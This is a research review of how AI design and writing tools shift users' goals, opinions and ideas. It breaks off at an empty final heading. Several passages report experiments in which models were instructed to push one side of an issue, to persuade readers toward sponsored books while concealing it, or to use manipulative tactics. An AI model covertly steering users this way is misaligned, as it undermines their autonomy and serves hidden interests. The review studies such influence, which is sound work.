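# How AI design partners change designers' goals, style and sense of ownership

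## Design goals and design tools that make proposals

Designers now do much of their work with software that makes proposals. A game level editor suggests a different map, an image generator returns several pictures for one sentence, and an engineering program computes dozens of shapes for the same part. The designer picks one, edits it and asks for more. The designer's goal may change along the way, and afterwards even the designer can find it hard to tell how much of that change came from the software.

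A design goal is what the designer wants the finished thing to achieve or be, including the criteria for comparing versions. Suppose an engineer wants a cheap bracket to hold a pump to a wall. She enters the loads and bolt positions into a program that computes shapes. It returns forty candidates, each labeled with its mass, and she starts comparing masses. An hour later she has chosen a spidery part that costs three times as much to make as a plain one, and she explains that a bracket like this ought to be as light as possible. Her goal has changed from low cost to low mass. This is an example of goal shift, a change in the designer's own goal or criteria during work with a tool.

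Now suppose that the program minimises mass by default and produces the same spidery part, but she still wants a cheap bracket. In this case of intent drift, the output has moved away from her goal, which has not changed.

The part on the screen is identical in both cases, so inspecting it can't reveal which one occurred. The two cases also call for different remedies. An engineer who suffers intent drift can complain that the part doesn't meet her standard, but after a goal shift she has no complaint, because the part meets her new standard. She would probably report being satisfied in a survey.

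"Intent drift" is a current term in research on video tools. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 video creators before building their own tool. In *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State*, they use the term for what happens as an idea develops from a rough thought into a script, a storyboard and finally a video. At each step the AI has to add detail, and in doing so it may reinterpret the idea. They also expect the creator's intent to evolve during the work. A gap between the first idea and the finished video can therefore include both drift and goal shift, and we can't tell how much of each from the gap alone.

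### Designers change their goals without AI

It would be easy to treat every goal shift as damage. Decades of research on how designers work point the other way.

*Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (Schön, 1983) describes a twenty-minute review between an architecture student, Petra, and her teacher, Quist. Petra was stuck trying to fit the shape of an elementary school to a sloping site. Quist laid tracing paper over her drawings and changed the problem. He said the slope was too irregular to follow, so she should impose a geometry on it and see what resulted. He stepped three L-shaped classrooms down the hill, noticed that level differences of five feet would make child-sized nooks, and ran a gallery through the design. Petra had planned the gallery as a passage, but by the end of the review Quist described it as "in a very minor way" the major thing.

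Schön's explanation is that any design move has consequences the designer did not intend. The situation "talks back", in his words, and a good designer responds by reconsidering the problem as well as the solution. Schön and Bennett (1996), in *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, describe designers who stop, think back over the work and reframe it so that both means and ends change. Their software example is Growltiger, an MIT program in which students drew a bridge truss, loaded it and watched it bend. The results surprised the students and changed how they understood the structure. But Growltiger only calculated how students' own structures would behave, whereas a program that proposes structures is closer to Quist drawing on his tracing paper.

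*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) provides more systematic evidence. Dorst and Cross analysed recordings of nine industrial designers, each with at least five years of experience, who had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train and thought aloud as they worked. None of them took the assignment as given. One designer, 26 minutes in, thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He was then shocked to learn that the train's toilets already opened onto the rails through a hole, and he adopted a new goal of changing the toilets too. Five judges gave his concept the highest creativity score of the nine, 7.6 out of 10. Another designer enlarged the task from a bin to a system for carrying litter out of the train, then shrank it again when time ran short. His concept came first in the overall judgement.

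Dorst and Cross describe this as the co-evolution of problem and solution, a model they take from earlier computational work by Maher and colleagues. The designer explores the problem, finds some partial structure in it, and uses that structure to begin a solution. The designer then develops the solution a little and uses what they learn to restate the problem. This repeats until the problem and solution fit each other. On this account, the designer does not fix the goal before starting to pursue it. *Beyond Problem Solving* (2025) reports the same pattern among designers of data visualisations, who attempted solutions to find out what mattered.

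The designers in the train study could ask for information sheets, and several sheets mentioned newspapers: they made up 40% of what was in the bins, cleaners complained about them, and the railway wanted to recycle. All nine designers concluded that the train should collect newspapers separately. They thought the idea was original and were convinced it would beat their competitors, yet all 21 students who did the same task in an earlier study had come up with it too. The information the experimenters provided had led all thirty people to the same idea without any AI. Any effect design software has on designers' goals is therefore an effect on people who could already be influenced in this way.

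In *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, Kruger and Cross (2006) went back to the same nine recordings and classed three of the designers as solution driven. These designers spent little time defining the problem and much time generating answers, and would reframe the problem to suit an emerging answer. They tended to score lower on overall quality and higher on creativity, but the evidence is weak because there were only three of them. Their creativity scores were 7.6, 6.8 and 3.2, and the 3.2 was the lowest of all nine. The study gives no good reason to think that working this way either helps or harms a design.

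A change of goal is not harmful in itself, and it is often how designers find out what they are making. The push can also come from something other than the designer's own sketch. Quist supplied it for Petra, and in the design team studied in *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, the team leader often started the process. The worry about AI is narrower and concerns goal authority, which is the power to set, revise and reject the goals of a piece of work, knowing where they came from. Petra could see Quist drawing, but the engineer with the bracket may never notice that the program printed masses instead of prices.

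### Mixed initiative

In a mixed-initiative system, both the person and the computer propose changes to the work. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the standard early paper on the idea, lists twelve factors that matter when software acts partly on its own, several of which concern uncertainty about what the user wants. Horvitz's example is LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

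The choice between acting and waiting follows from expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does have it, and *C* the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If an unwanted interruption costs three times what welcome help is worth, the system should act only when it is more than 75% sure.

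In this calculation, the user's goal is fixed. The user either wants to schedule a meeting or does not, and the system's action succeeds or fails accordingly but does not change the goal. This assumption is reasonable for scheduling but poor for designing a bracket, because seeing forty candidate designs may make the engineer want a light one.

Horvitz treats the user's goal as something for software to infer and serve. Researchers who took mixed-initiative interaction into creative work dropped that assumption, and some reversed it. In *Boosting Computational Creativity with Human Interaction in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creation Tasks*, Liapis and Yannakakis define mixed-initiative co-creation as making artifacts through the interaction of a human initiative and a computational one. They count it as a creative success when the software's suggestions move the boundaries of what the user considers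 possible and appropriate. By that standard, a tool that leaves the user's criteria unchanged may have underperformed. They had argued earlier that such tools foster creativity by disrupting people's aesthetic criteria.

They also distinguish three kinds of initiative, drawn from the study of dialogue. Task initiative is deciding what the exchange is about, speaker initiative is deciding when each side contributes, and outcome initiative is deciding that the problem is solved. The distinction is useful because a tool can have one kind without the others. In their drawing game Iconoscope, a computer assistant makes suggestions only when the player calls it up, so the player keeps speaker initiative. Their level editor Sentient Sketchbook offers alternatives unasked, but the designer still decides what to build and when the map is finished.

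None of the three determines who shapes the goal. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, makes this point with two examples. A system that asks a clarifying question takes the initiative without shaping what the user wants. If it instead fills in a default without telling the user, it shapes the intent it acts on, even though it has taken no initiative.

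How much a default matters depends on what it replaces, and Ram and colleagues separate three cases. Say the engineer has not named a material and the program picks steel. If she does not care, any reasonable choice will do. If she had aluminium in mind and forgot to mention it, the result is intent drift. If she had not made up her mind, and would have formed a view on seeing the alternatives, then the default has closed a question that she never got to consider. Goal shift is most likely to slip in through this last kind of gap, because there is no earlier decision for the steel to contradict. (Ram and colleagues classify how systems treat intent, not what goes on in users' heads, so their counts do not say how often it happens.)

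The research leans towards art and games. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 papers. It included only artistic tasks whose end goals shift during the work and excluded technical problem-solving with a goal fixed in advance. Because shifting goals were a condition of inclusion, the review cannot show how much the AI contributed to the shifts.

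### Four kinds of tool

*Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces* (Deterding, Hook and Fiebrink, 2017) describes a spectrum with traditional computer-aided design (CAD), where the computer carries out the human's decisions, at one end and autonomous computer art at the other. Level editors, which are programs for laying out the maps and terrain of video games, sit in the middle. In Tanagra, the designer specifies "beats" of play, such as a jump to kill an opponent, and the program builds the detailed terrain, invents any beats the designer left out and keeps checking that a player could finish the level. In Sentient Sketchbook, the designer draws a coarse map and the program evolves alternatives to it.

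A designer using an image generator describes a scene in writing, receives one or more images, and chooses among them. The designer then rewords the description or marks a region for the program to redo, and repeats the process. Every image includes many details the designer didn't specify, such as the light, the furniture and the period, and each is an implicit proposal. Over many rounds, the results often move away from what the designer first intended. *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026) calls this cumulative generation drift.

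Generative design is CAD software that computes many possible shapes for a part. The engineer specifies where the part attaches, what forces it must bear, what space it may fill and what quantity the program should minimise or maximise (the objective function). Many of these programs use topology optimisation, which removes material the part doesn't need. The program uses only preferences expressed as numbers or limits to compute the shapes, and the engineer then chooses among the results.

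CAD assistants driven by language models take a request in ordinary words, such as one for an L-shaped bracket with four bolt holes, and write the commands or program code that builds the model. Most requests don't specify most of the dimensions, so the assistant supplies them. It also has to settle the CAD design intent, an engineering term for the dimensions, constraints and relations that determine how a model should behave when someone edits it later. For example, the assistant settles whether the holes stay centred when someone widens the plate, even if the engineer never thought about it.

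### Changing the artifact and changing the target

*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that names what such tools can change. It calls the standard that determines what counts as success the "target", which is close to a design goal with its criteria. In its example, a person asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop. If the person then asks for a brighter picture with less background blur, only the artifact changes. If they ask for several rough versions from different angles before any refinement, the procedure changes. If they look at the images and realise that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead, the target changes, and even a flawless picture of a modern coffee shop no longer counts as a success.

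The amount of interaction doesn't show whether a designer has refined an image or changed their goal. A designer can spend a long conversation refining one picture toward the same goal, or change the goal after seeing a single image. The two can also be hard to distinguish. Someone who keeps asking for an image to look "more human" seems to be making small corrections, but may be discovering that they want a different image.

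Fourati and colleagues allow that the café lover may have wanted a café all along. They call a target revealed when interaction brings out a standard the person already had, refined when it makes a vague standard precise, and constituted when it forms a new standard or replaces the old one. In the bracket example, the engineer's target was revealed if she always cared about weight and the printed masses reminded her, refined if "cheap" came to mean cheap to ship as well as cheap to make, and constituted if weight replaced cost. Only the last is a goal shift in the full sense, and we can't tell from her final choice which of the three happened.

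### Measuring a change of goal

Experiments on AI design tools measure several different things, and some of them bear on goals much more closely than others. In rising order of relevance:

1. Changed outputs. People who use the tool make lighter brackets than people who do not. This could be goal shift, or intent drift, or it could mean only that the tool makes light brackets easy.
2. Changed criteria. People judge differently after using the tool. Researchers might ask them to rank the same ten brackets before and after, or work out from their choices how much extra cost they will accept to save a gram. The engineer's standard can move in this way without her noticing.
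3. Changed stated goals. The engineer wrote "cheap" at the start and writes "light" at the end. This is direct evidence, though people also adjust their stated aims to fit what they happened to produce.
4. Goals still endorsed later. Some days afterwards, away from the tool, the engineer looks at the price of the part and at how she came to care about its weight, and either stands by the new goal or gives it up.

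Later endorsement needs its own measurement because a goal can stop changing without the designer approving of it. In the model of Fourati and colleagues, a person may be pleased with an artifact and still reject the target it serves. Whether later endorsement is enough to make a goal the designer's own is a question for theories of autonomy, but researchers can help answer it only if they ask designers whether they endorse their goals.

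To show that a tool shifts designers' goals, researchers need a record of each designer's goals from before the tool made its first proposal. Otherwise they can rely only on the finished design and the designer's memory. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), in which people designed health displays with generative AI, warns against treating the designs as straightforward evidence of what people wanted, since the model contributed to them too. The record has to be fairly specific. If the recorded goal is only "a cheap bracket", almost any later preference could pass for a refinement of it, whereas a price ceiling and a ranking of cost against weight would make a reversal visible.

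Such a study also needs a comparison group that does the same task without AI, because the designers on the train project changed their goals using only paper and information sheets. If 60% of people with the tool end up with a different goal, and 50% of those without it do too, the tool accounts for roughly ten percentage points. Even equal percentages would not rule out an effect of the tool, since both groups might change their goals equally often while only the group with the tool moves towards whatever it displays. The strongest study would therefore also randomly vary what the tool displays, showing masses to some engineers and prices to others, and check whether their goals shift to match.

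## How suggestions come to settle what a designer wants

A design tool can change what someone wants simply by showing options. Suppose a designer starting on a folding bicycle wants it to be "easy to live with", which rules out very little. Her software shows her six frames, and she picks a thin, very light one because it looks right to her. When a colleague asks what she is going for, she says that people should be able to carry the bicycle upstairs in one hand, though she had not thought about stairs before she saw that frame.

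She began with an unsettled wish, the tool gave her a set of options, she recognised one as right, and she came away with a firmer preference that the options had helped to form. Ram and colleagues call this candidate steering, in which the system offers options and the person's choice among them settles what the person wants. By their definition, different options would have produced a different intent. If all six frames had used bolted joints and standard parts, she might now be telling her colleague about repairs.

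When a designer recognizes a frame as the one she wants, its influence on her is hard to notice. She would say "That's the one" whether the frame matched a wish she already had or had just created that wish. Fourati and colleagues would call her target revealed in the first case and constituted in the second, but the two can feel the same to her.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Psychologists studied this process long before AI design tools existed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, summarise research showing that people often form a preference on the spot, from the framing of the question and the alternatives in view, instead of consulting a stable internal ranking. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when it was described by survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical.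 People's answers also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. A designer could easily prefer one of six bicycle frames in a grid of pictures and a different one in a table of their masses.

Making a choice may then change the preference again. In the usual experiment, called the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's down. The traditional explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) say that researchers have obtained this result repeatedly over 50 years, but they argue that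 most of this work has a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen had identified.

The flaw is that ratings are noisy. Suppose the designer rates two frames 6 out of 10, but her real liking for them is 6.5 and 5.5. If she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be closer to 6.5 and 5.5. The gap between her ratings has grown from zero to about one point, though her liking never changed. Her choice revealed a difference that didn't show in her first ratings, and the standard analysis counts that as a change of preference.

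*When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes two replies to the criticism. Sagarin and Skowronski pointed out that it treats choices as perfectly reliable signs of preference. The paper reports their formal result that the criticism matters less the more random the choices are, and choices between similar items may be fairly random. Sharot and colleagues ran experiments with "blind" choices, in which participants felt that they were choosing but were not. Such choices can't reveal a hidden preference, yet participants' preferences still shifted afterwards.

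So choosing probably does change preferences, but we can't tell from the older experiments by how much. Kanwal and Tran report that the change occurs most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as it is for many designers at the start of a project. However, the experiments measured how much people liked particular items rather than their goals. Liking one light frame more is different from caring more about lightness, although it could lead to it.

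Chen and Risen's criticism also applies to design software. If a log shows that a designer kept picking light frames and later described lightness as her priority, the picks may have formed the priority or merely revealed it. This is another reason for experimenters to randomize what the tool displays.

### What systems assume about the user's intent

Ram and colleagues studied the software side of the same process. They reviewed 198 papers from eleven human-computer interaction venues, published from 2016 to August 2026, and classified the systems by six facets of intent.

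| Facet | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | How high-level the request is | An end state, a specific operation, or a movement for the system to copy |
| Gap | What the system assumes about details the user left out | Any choice will do, the user has an answer but hasn't given it, or the user hasn't decided |
| Commitment | How firmly the system takes the user to want it | A desire to weigh against others, or an intention to carry out |
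| Explicitness | How directly the user expressed it | Stated, or left for the system to infer |
| Provenance | Who determined the intent that the system acts on | The user, the system, or both |
| Temporal scope | How long the intent guides the system | The current turn, a period of fading influence, or until the user revises it |

Provenance, or where an intent comes from, bears most directly on goals. Ram and colleagues call an intent co-authored when it comes from both the user and the system, and they found three ways this happens. One is candidate steering. In CoExploreDS, for example, the software generates possible problems and solutions as points on a map, and the ones the designer accepts determine where the exploration goes next.

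In proactive steering, the system introduces considerations the designer hadn't raised. The bicycle software might ask whether the frame has to fit under a train seat. The designer had no view on this, but the question sounds sensible, so fitting under the seat becomes a requirement. In autonomous completion, the system decides something the user never specified, sometimes without the user noticing. agentAR, which builds a whole augmented-reality application from a spoken description, chooses the application's structure this way, and CAD assistants do much the same with dimensions.

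Co-authored intent was more common in these systems than intent from the user or the system alone. Most systems generated something first and asked the user to react to it, even when the user already had a specific answer in mind. Ram and colleagues say this is partly because generating candidates has become so easy that systems show something by default. Almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative preference from a commitment. If a designer clicks on a frame just to see it from the side, such a system may treat the click as a decision and build the next six frames around it.

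Ram and colleagues define candidate steering partly by the claim that other candidates would have produced a different intent. They did not test this claim on anyone, since the taxonomy covers systems and not their users' attitudes.

### An illustrative calculation

A made-up model shows how much repeated choices could change what a designer wants. Suppose the bicycle designer cares equally about lightness and repairability, giving each a weight of 0.5. Every frame has a profile with its own weights for these two qualities. Each time she picks a frame, her weights move 20% of the way towards its profile.

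Suppose that every frame on the screen has the profile (0.9, 0.1), very light and hard to repair. After each pick her new repairability weight is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 × 0.1, so after *n* picks it is

*r* = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ.

Over five rounds, her weight on repairability falls from 0.5 to 0.42, 0.36, 0.30, 0.26 and finally about 0.23. She now cares more than three times as much about lightness as about repairability, although nobody has argued against repairability. If every frame has the profile (0.5, 0.5) instead, her weights stay at 0.5 whichever frames she picks.

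Whether a varied screen is safe depends on the kind of variety. Suppose each screen shows a light frame at (0.9, 0.1) and a repairable one at (0.1, 0.9), and she picks whichever scores higher on her current weights. The first round is a tie, so she picks arbitrarily. If she takes the light frame, her lightness weight rises to 0.58. The light frame then scores 0.56 against 0.44 and wins every later round, and she again ends up at 0.23 for repairability. If she takes the repairable frame first, she ends up at 0.77. Over a large group of designers the average would stay near 0.5, so a researcher who compared only group averages would miss that every designer's priorities had changed.

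The 20% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2%, which might suit someone with firm priorities, five rounds of light frames would lower repairability only to 0.46. The model also leaves out the possibility that she rejects all six flimsy frames.

### Assistants with built-in views

Researchers have tested whether suggestions influence people by randomly assigning them to assistants built to lean one way. *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports the experiment closest to design. The researchers asked 180 people to propose solutions to practical problems, once alone and once after chatting with an assistant built on GPT-4. Each person worked on one topic, which was economics, automation or workplace hierarchy. The assistant was instructed to support one side of the topic, support the other, or stay neutral.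 On automation, for instance, one version favoured efficiency and its opposite favoured keeping jobs.

They then had GPT-4 score each proposal from 0 to 10 according to which side it reflected. Three human raters checked a sample of the economics proposals and largely agreed with the scores. Proposals averaged 7.5 when the assistant supported the side at the top of the scale, 3.7 when it supported the side at the bottom, and 5.9 when people worked alone. The neutral assistant made no significant difference, which suggests that the assistant's lean mattered rather than its presence. People's sense of how much they had been influenced did not correlate with how far the values in their proposals had moved. People also felt less ownership of their ideas after working with any of the assistants.

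Guo and colleagues asked people about their values before the task but not after it, so these results show what people submitted but not whether their values changed. Someone who cares about jobs may have submitted a proposal for automation simply because the assistant had supplied one and the five minutes were nearly up.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that also measured attitudes afterwards. In it, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had prompted to argue one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good, and the assistant that criticised it had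 an equally large effect in the other direction.

In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Few people noticed the bias. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of people who agreed with them and 30% of people who didn't.

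Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task because they worried that stating an opinion would commit people to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound. After the task, the researchers asked people what they had believed beforehand, and the assistants had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If the same happens in design, asking designers after a session what they originally wanted will make goal shifts look smaller than they were.

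### "Do I agree?"

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with such an assistant, replaying each session on screen to help them recall it. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was an easier question, and it took little for them to agree. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the positives accepted one critical suggestion after another, explaining that "they weren't wrong!" Even when nearly all the suggestions are true, a writer can end up with an essay they never meant to write.

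Rejecting suggestions did not fully protect people from the assistant's influence either. Some writers who disliked what the assistant offered wrote rebuttals to it, so the assistant still determined the subject. They still felt in control because they could edit or delete anything. One noticed having left an "original neutral stance" but didn't mind, because any of the text could still be changed. However, writers could only reject the suggestions they were shown, and had no control over which ones appeared.

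Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent much of the saved time judging suggestions. They wrote about a narrower range of topics than people working alone, and their topics followed the assistant's. The reanalysis helps explain the 2023 result but does not replicate it, because it uses the same sessions.

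Some of the same researchers published new data in *Science Advances* in 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote about questions such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted no suggestions, so the effect can't come only from people defending text they had accepted.

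### Warnings and labels

The same researchers warned people of the bias both before and after the task, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

Other experiments were more encouraging. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI agent that tried to move people's beliefs in a negative direction shifted them by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 3.3 points in a second group, whose interface exposed the agent's manipulative tactics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a milder measure, a message about the chatbot's political bias. A light version of the message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 23%, and a heavy version reduced it by 28%. But that chatbot was trying to correct people's misconceptions, so the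 message made the corrections less effective.

The three results are compatible. A general warning gives people nothing to act on when the next suggestion looks reasonable, but a note identifying the tactic in a particular sentence does. The tasks also differed, however, and someone arguing with a chatbot may be more on guard than someone accepting a suggested half sentence. Choosing from a gallery of bicycle frames is more like accepting the suggested text than arguing with a chatbot.

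### Steering for money

A company that sells parts or advertising might want a design assistant to steer designers in a particular direction. Such steering works in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so that sponsored books were no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

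With the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, not significantly more than with search. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did. The way the chatbot talked about the books therefore affected choices much more than their position did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the figure only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and people were even worse at identifying which books it had promoted.

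Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, to test how much they valued it. People who had faced a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Most people who had kept their book kept it again, but the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had faced a persuasive chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used search.

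This shows experimentally that a chatbot can steer purchases when instructed to. It doesn't show that any company gives such instructions, although Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations. Commercial steering in design tools, such as a CAD assistant favouring a supplier's bolts or a particular grade of aluminium, is a plausible extension of the shopping result, but the evidence here doesn't document a case.

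If it did happen, it would not always change a designer's goal. An assistant that puts one supplier's hinge into every frame without telling the designer causes at most intent drift, because she can still say she wanted a cheaper hinge. The assistant would cause a goal shift if it persuaded her to care about something only that supplier's hinge does well, such as folding without a click.

### How far this carries over to design goals

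These experiments measured proposals, opinions about public questions and choices of books, not design goals. But there are reasons to expect something similar in design. An early design goal is often as loose as a casual opinion about social media, and a designer looking through candidates is also asking whether she agrees with something she didn't think of. Guo and colleagues' task, proposing a solution to a practical problem, is close to concept design.

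There are also reasons for caution. Many design goals come from outside the designer, such as a client's price or a standard for the load a frame must survive, and no suggestion will change them. Designers can also draw on experience. One participant in Guo and colleagues' experiment, who had 19 years in the field the problem came from, was mostly irritated by the assistant. Finally, the writing assistants and the persuasive chatbot worked through language, whereas a picture of a frame contains no argument.

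The length of design work could have the opposite effect. Participants in the writing experiments spent a few minutes on one question, while a designer may go through dozens of rounds in which each choice determines what she sees next. On balance, suggestions probably shift criteria that designers hold loosely early in a project. The size of these shifts is unknown, and there is little reason to expect them in firm requirements.

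### Eighteen designers and one value each

In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) observed 18 interaction designers, with 2 to 24 years of experience, as they tried to keep to a chosen value while working with AI. Each designer picked one value from a list of ten, such as privacy, sustainability or creativity, and then had 20 minutes to sketch a future AI tool for designers around that value, using ChatGPT or a similar system. The designers thought aloud as they worked and were interviewed afterward.

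Most of the designers picked efficiency. They chose it before they opened the AI tool, so nothing in the session can have caused the choice. The researchers suspect that the tools these designers use every day had already narrowed what they could imagine. That may be true, but efficiency is a common priority in product design anyway. The efficiency group then settled on concepts quickly and easily, and many of their sketches looked alike, with automated workflows and AI that puts tasks in order. Designers who had picked creativity, sustainability, autonomy or growth had a harder time. They reworded their prompts repeatedly and rejected more of the AI's output.

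In 13 of the 18 sessions, the researchers saw designers accept AI suggestions too early. One UX designer accepted a list of ideas because they seemed solid and related to the chosen value, and realised only later that there had been much more to explore. The researchers attributed this to a kind of technical authority. The suggestions used the right terminology and mentioned the designer's own value, which made them look like the product of a thorough search. But research on fixation has found that designers also settle early when they work on paper, and the study had no comparison group working without AI, so the 13 cases don't show how much the AI added.

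Working with the AI also helped some designers find out what they meant. A design director who had chosen creativity as a value kept having to explain it to ChatGPT, and concluded that it meant making unexpected connections between distant concepts. This more precise goal came more from writing prompts than from anything ChatGPT proposed. A design lead who had also chosen creativity had the opposite experience, saying, "I couldn't tell where my own values ended and ChatGPT's began".

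Some of the finished sketches seemed to conflict with the values written on them. A product manager with 24 years of experience had chosen autonomy, but drew a tool that automatically checks whether design elements meet an organisation's standards, with no visible way for a designer to overrule it. The manager may have still wanted autonomy and overlooked the missing control, which would be intent drift. Or the manager may have come to understand "autonomy" as something a tool like this could satisfy. The label was the same at the start and end of the session, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

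## Effects of AI examples on ideas and style

In Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues' study of 18 interaction designers, many sketches by designers who had chosen efficiency looked alike. One possible cause is design fixation, sticking to the features of an example or early idea without good reason. Researchers studied it long before image generators existed.

*Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes Jansson and Smith's classic 1991 experiments. The researchers asked student designers for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Students who also saw a picture of an existing solution tended to repeat its main features, even when told to avoid particular ones.

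The pictures contained deliberate flaws. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) reused the three tasks and described the flaws. The coffee cup could leak, the measuring device worked only in fixed steps although the task called for continuously variable amounts, and the rack made it very hard to load a bicycle in the centre. The flaws matter because designers often have a good reason to copy from an example, such as saving time, but they have no reason to copy a feature that makes a spill-proof cup leak.

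Fixation is therefore different from goal shift, because a student who drew a leaking cup presumably still wanted one that didn't spill.

Most examples have no planted flaws, which makes it harder to tell why a designer's ideas resemble them. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) discusses several explanations. Designers may conform to the example without noticing, or knowingly reuse a part that works while they concentrate on another. The example may also have used up an obvious idea that they would otherwise have had themselves. In one of the paper's experiments, half the participants saw examples at the start and half saw them after twenty minutes. Those who saw them at the start went on to cover fewer kinds of solution, as we'd expect if the examples had used up the obvious ideas. This would explain the loss of variety, but not why designers copy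 flaws such as a leak.

### An experiment with an image generator

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with AI. Sixty people with some experience of visual design, many of them students, had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example avatar, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers planned to track. Twenty people had no other support, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney.

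Two raters counted the example's features in each sketch without knowing which group had drawn it. They also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar designs. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability that Midjourney had made each measure worse, compared with no support.

| Measure | How the researchers scored it | Probability that Midjourney made it worse |
|---|---|---|
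| Fixation | Share of the example's 14 features that appear in a sketch | Over 99% |
| Fluency | Number of sketches a person drew | 76% |
| Variety | Number of clusters that a person's sketches fall into | 86% |
| Originality | Share of the other participants with no sketch in the same cluster | 97% |

This experiment's only strong finding is that AI increased fixation. The model's estimates imply that a typical sketch had about 3.3 of the 14 features when people worked without support and about 4.9 when they used Midjourney. Summaries of the experiment usually also include fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for those effects is weaker. The evidence for fewer ideas is thin, and the Midjourney group drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third. Originality very probably fell, but only from about 0.86 to 0.83, which means that about 10 of the other 59 participants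 had a similar idea, instead of about 8.

Google Images had a similar harmful effect. It raised the typical sketch's feature count to about 4.6, and people who used it probably drew fewer sketches than those with no support. Much of the effect may therefore come from looking at pictures of any kind.

Some people had apparently fixed on the robot in the example before Midjourney showed them anything, and its images then reinforced the idea. More than half of the 117 prompts people wrote mentioned a robot or chatbot. The prompts averaged three and a half words, and 44% contained a word copied from the written task. Humanoid robots much like the example appeared in 44% of Midjourney's images, and the more of the example's features the images had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a rank correlation of 0.56).

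Other participants moved away from the robot but became fixated on something else. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces that closely followed the generated images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score didn't measure this because it counted only resemblance to the original robot.

A friendly robot is a reasonable avatar for a chatbot, and nobody rated how well the sketches suited the task. The experiment therefore shows that people who used Midjourney stayed closer to the example, but not that their sketches suited the task any less. The researchers ran it in May 2023, with a version of Midjourney that is now long out of date.

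### Fixation within the models

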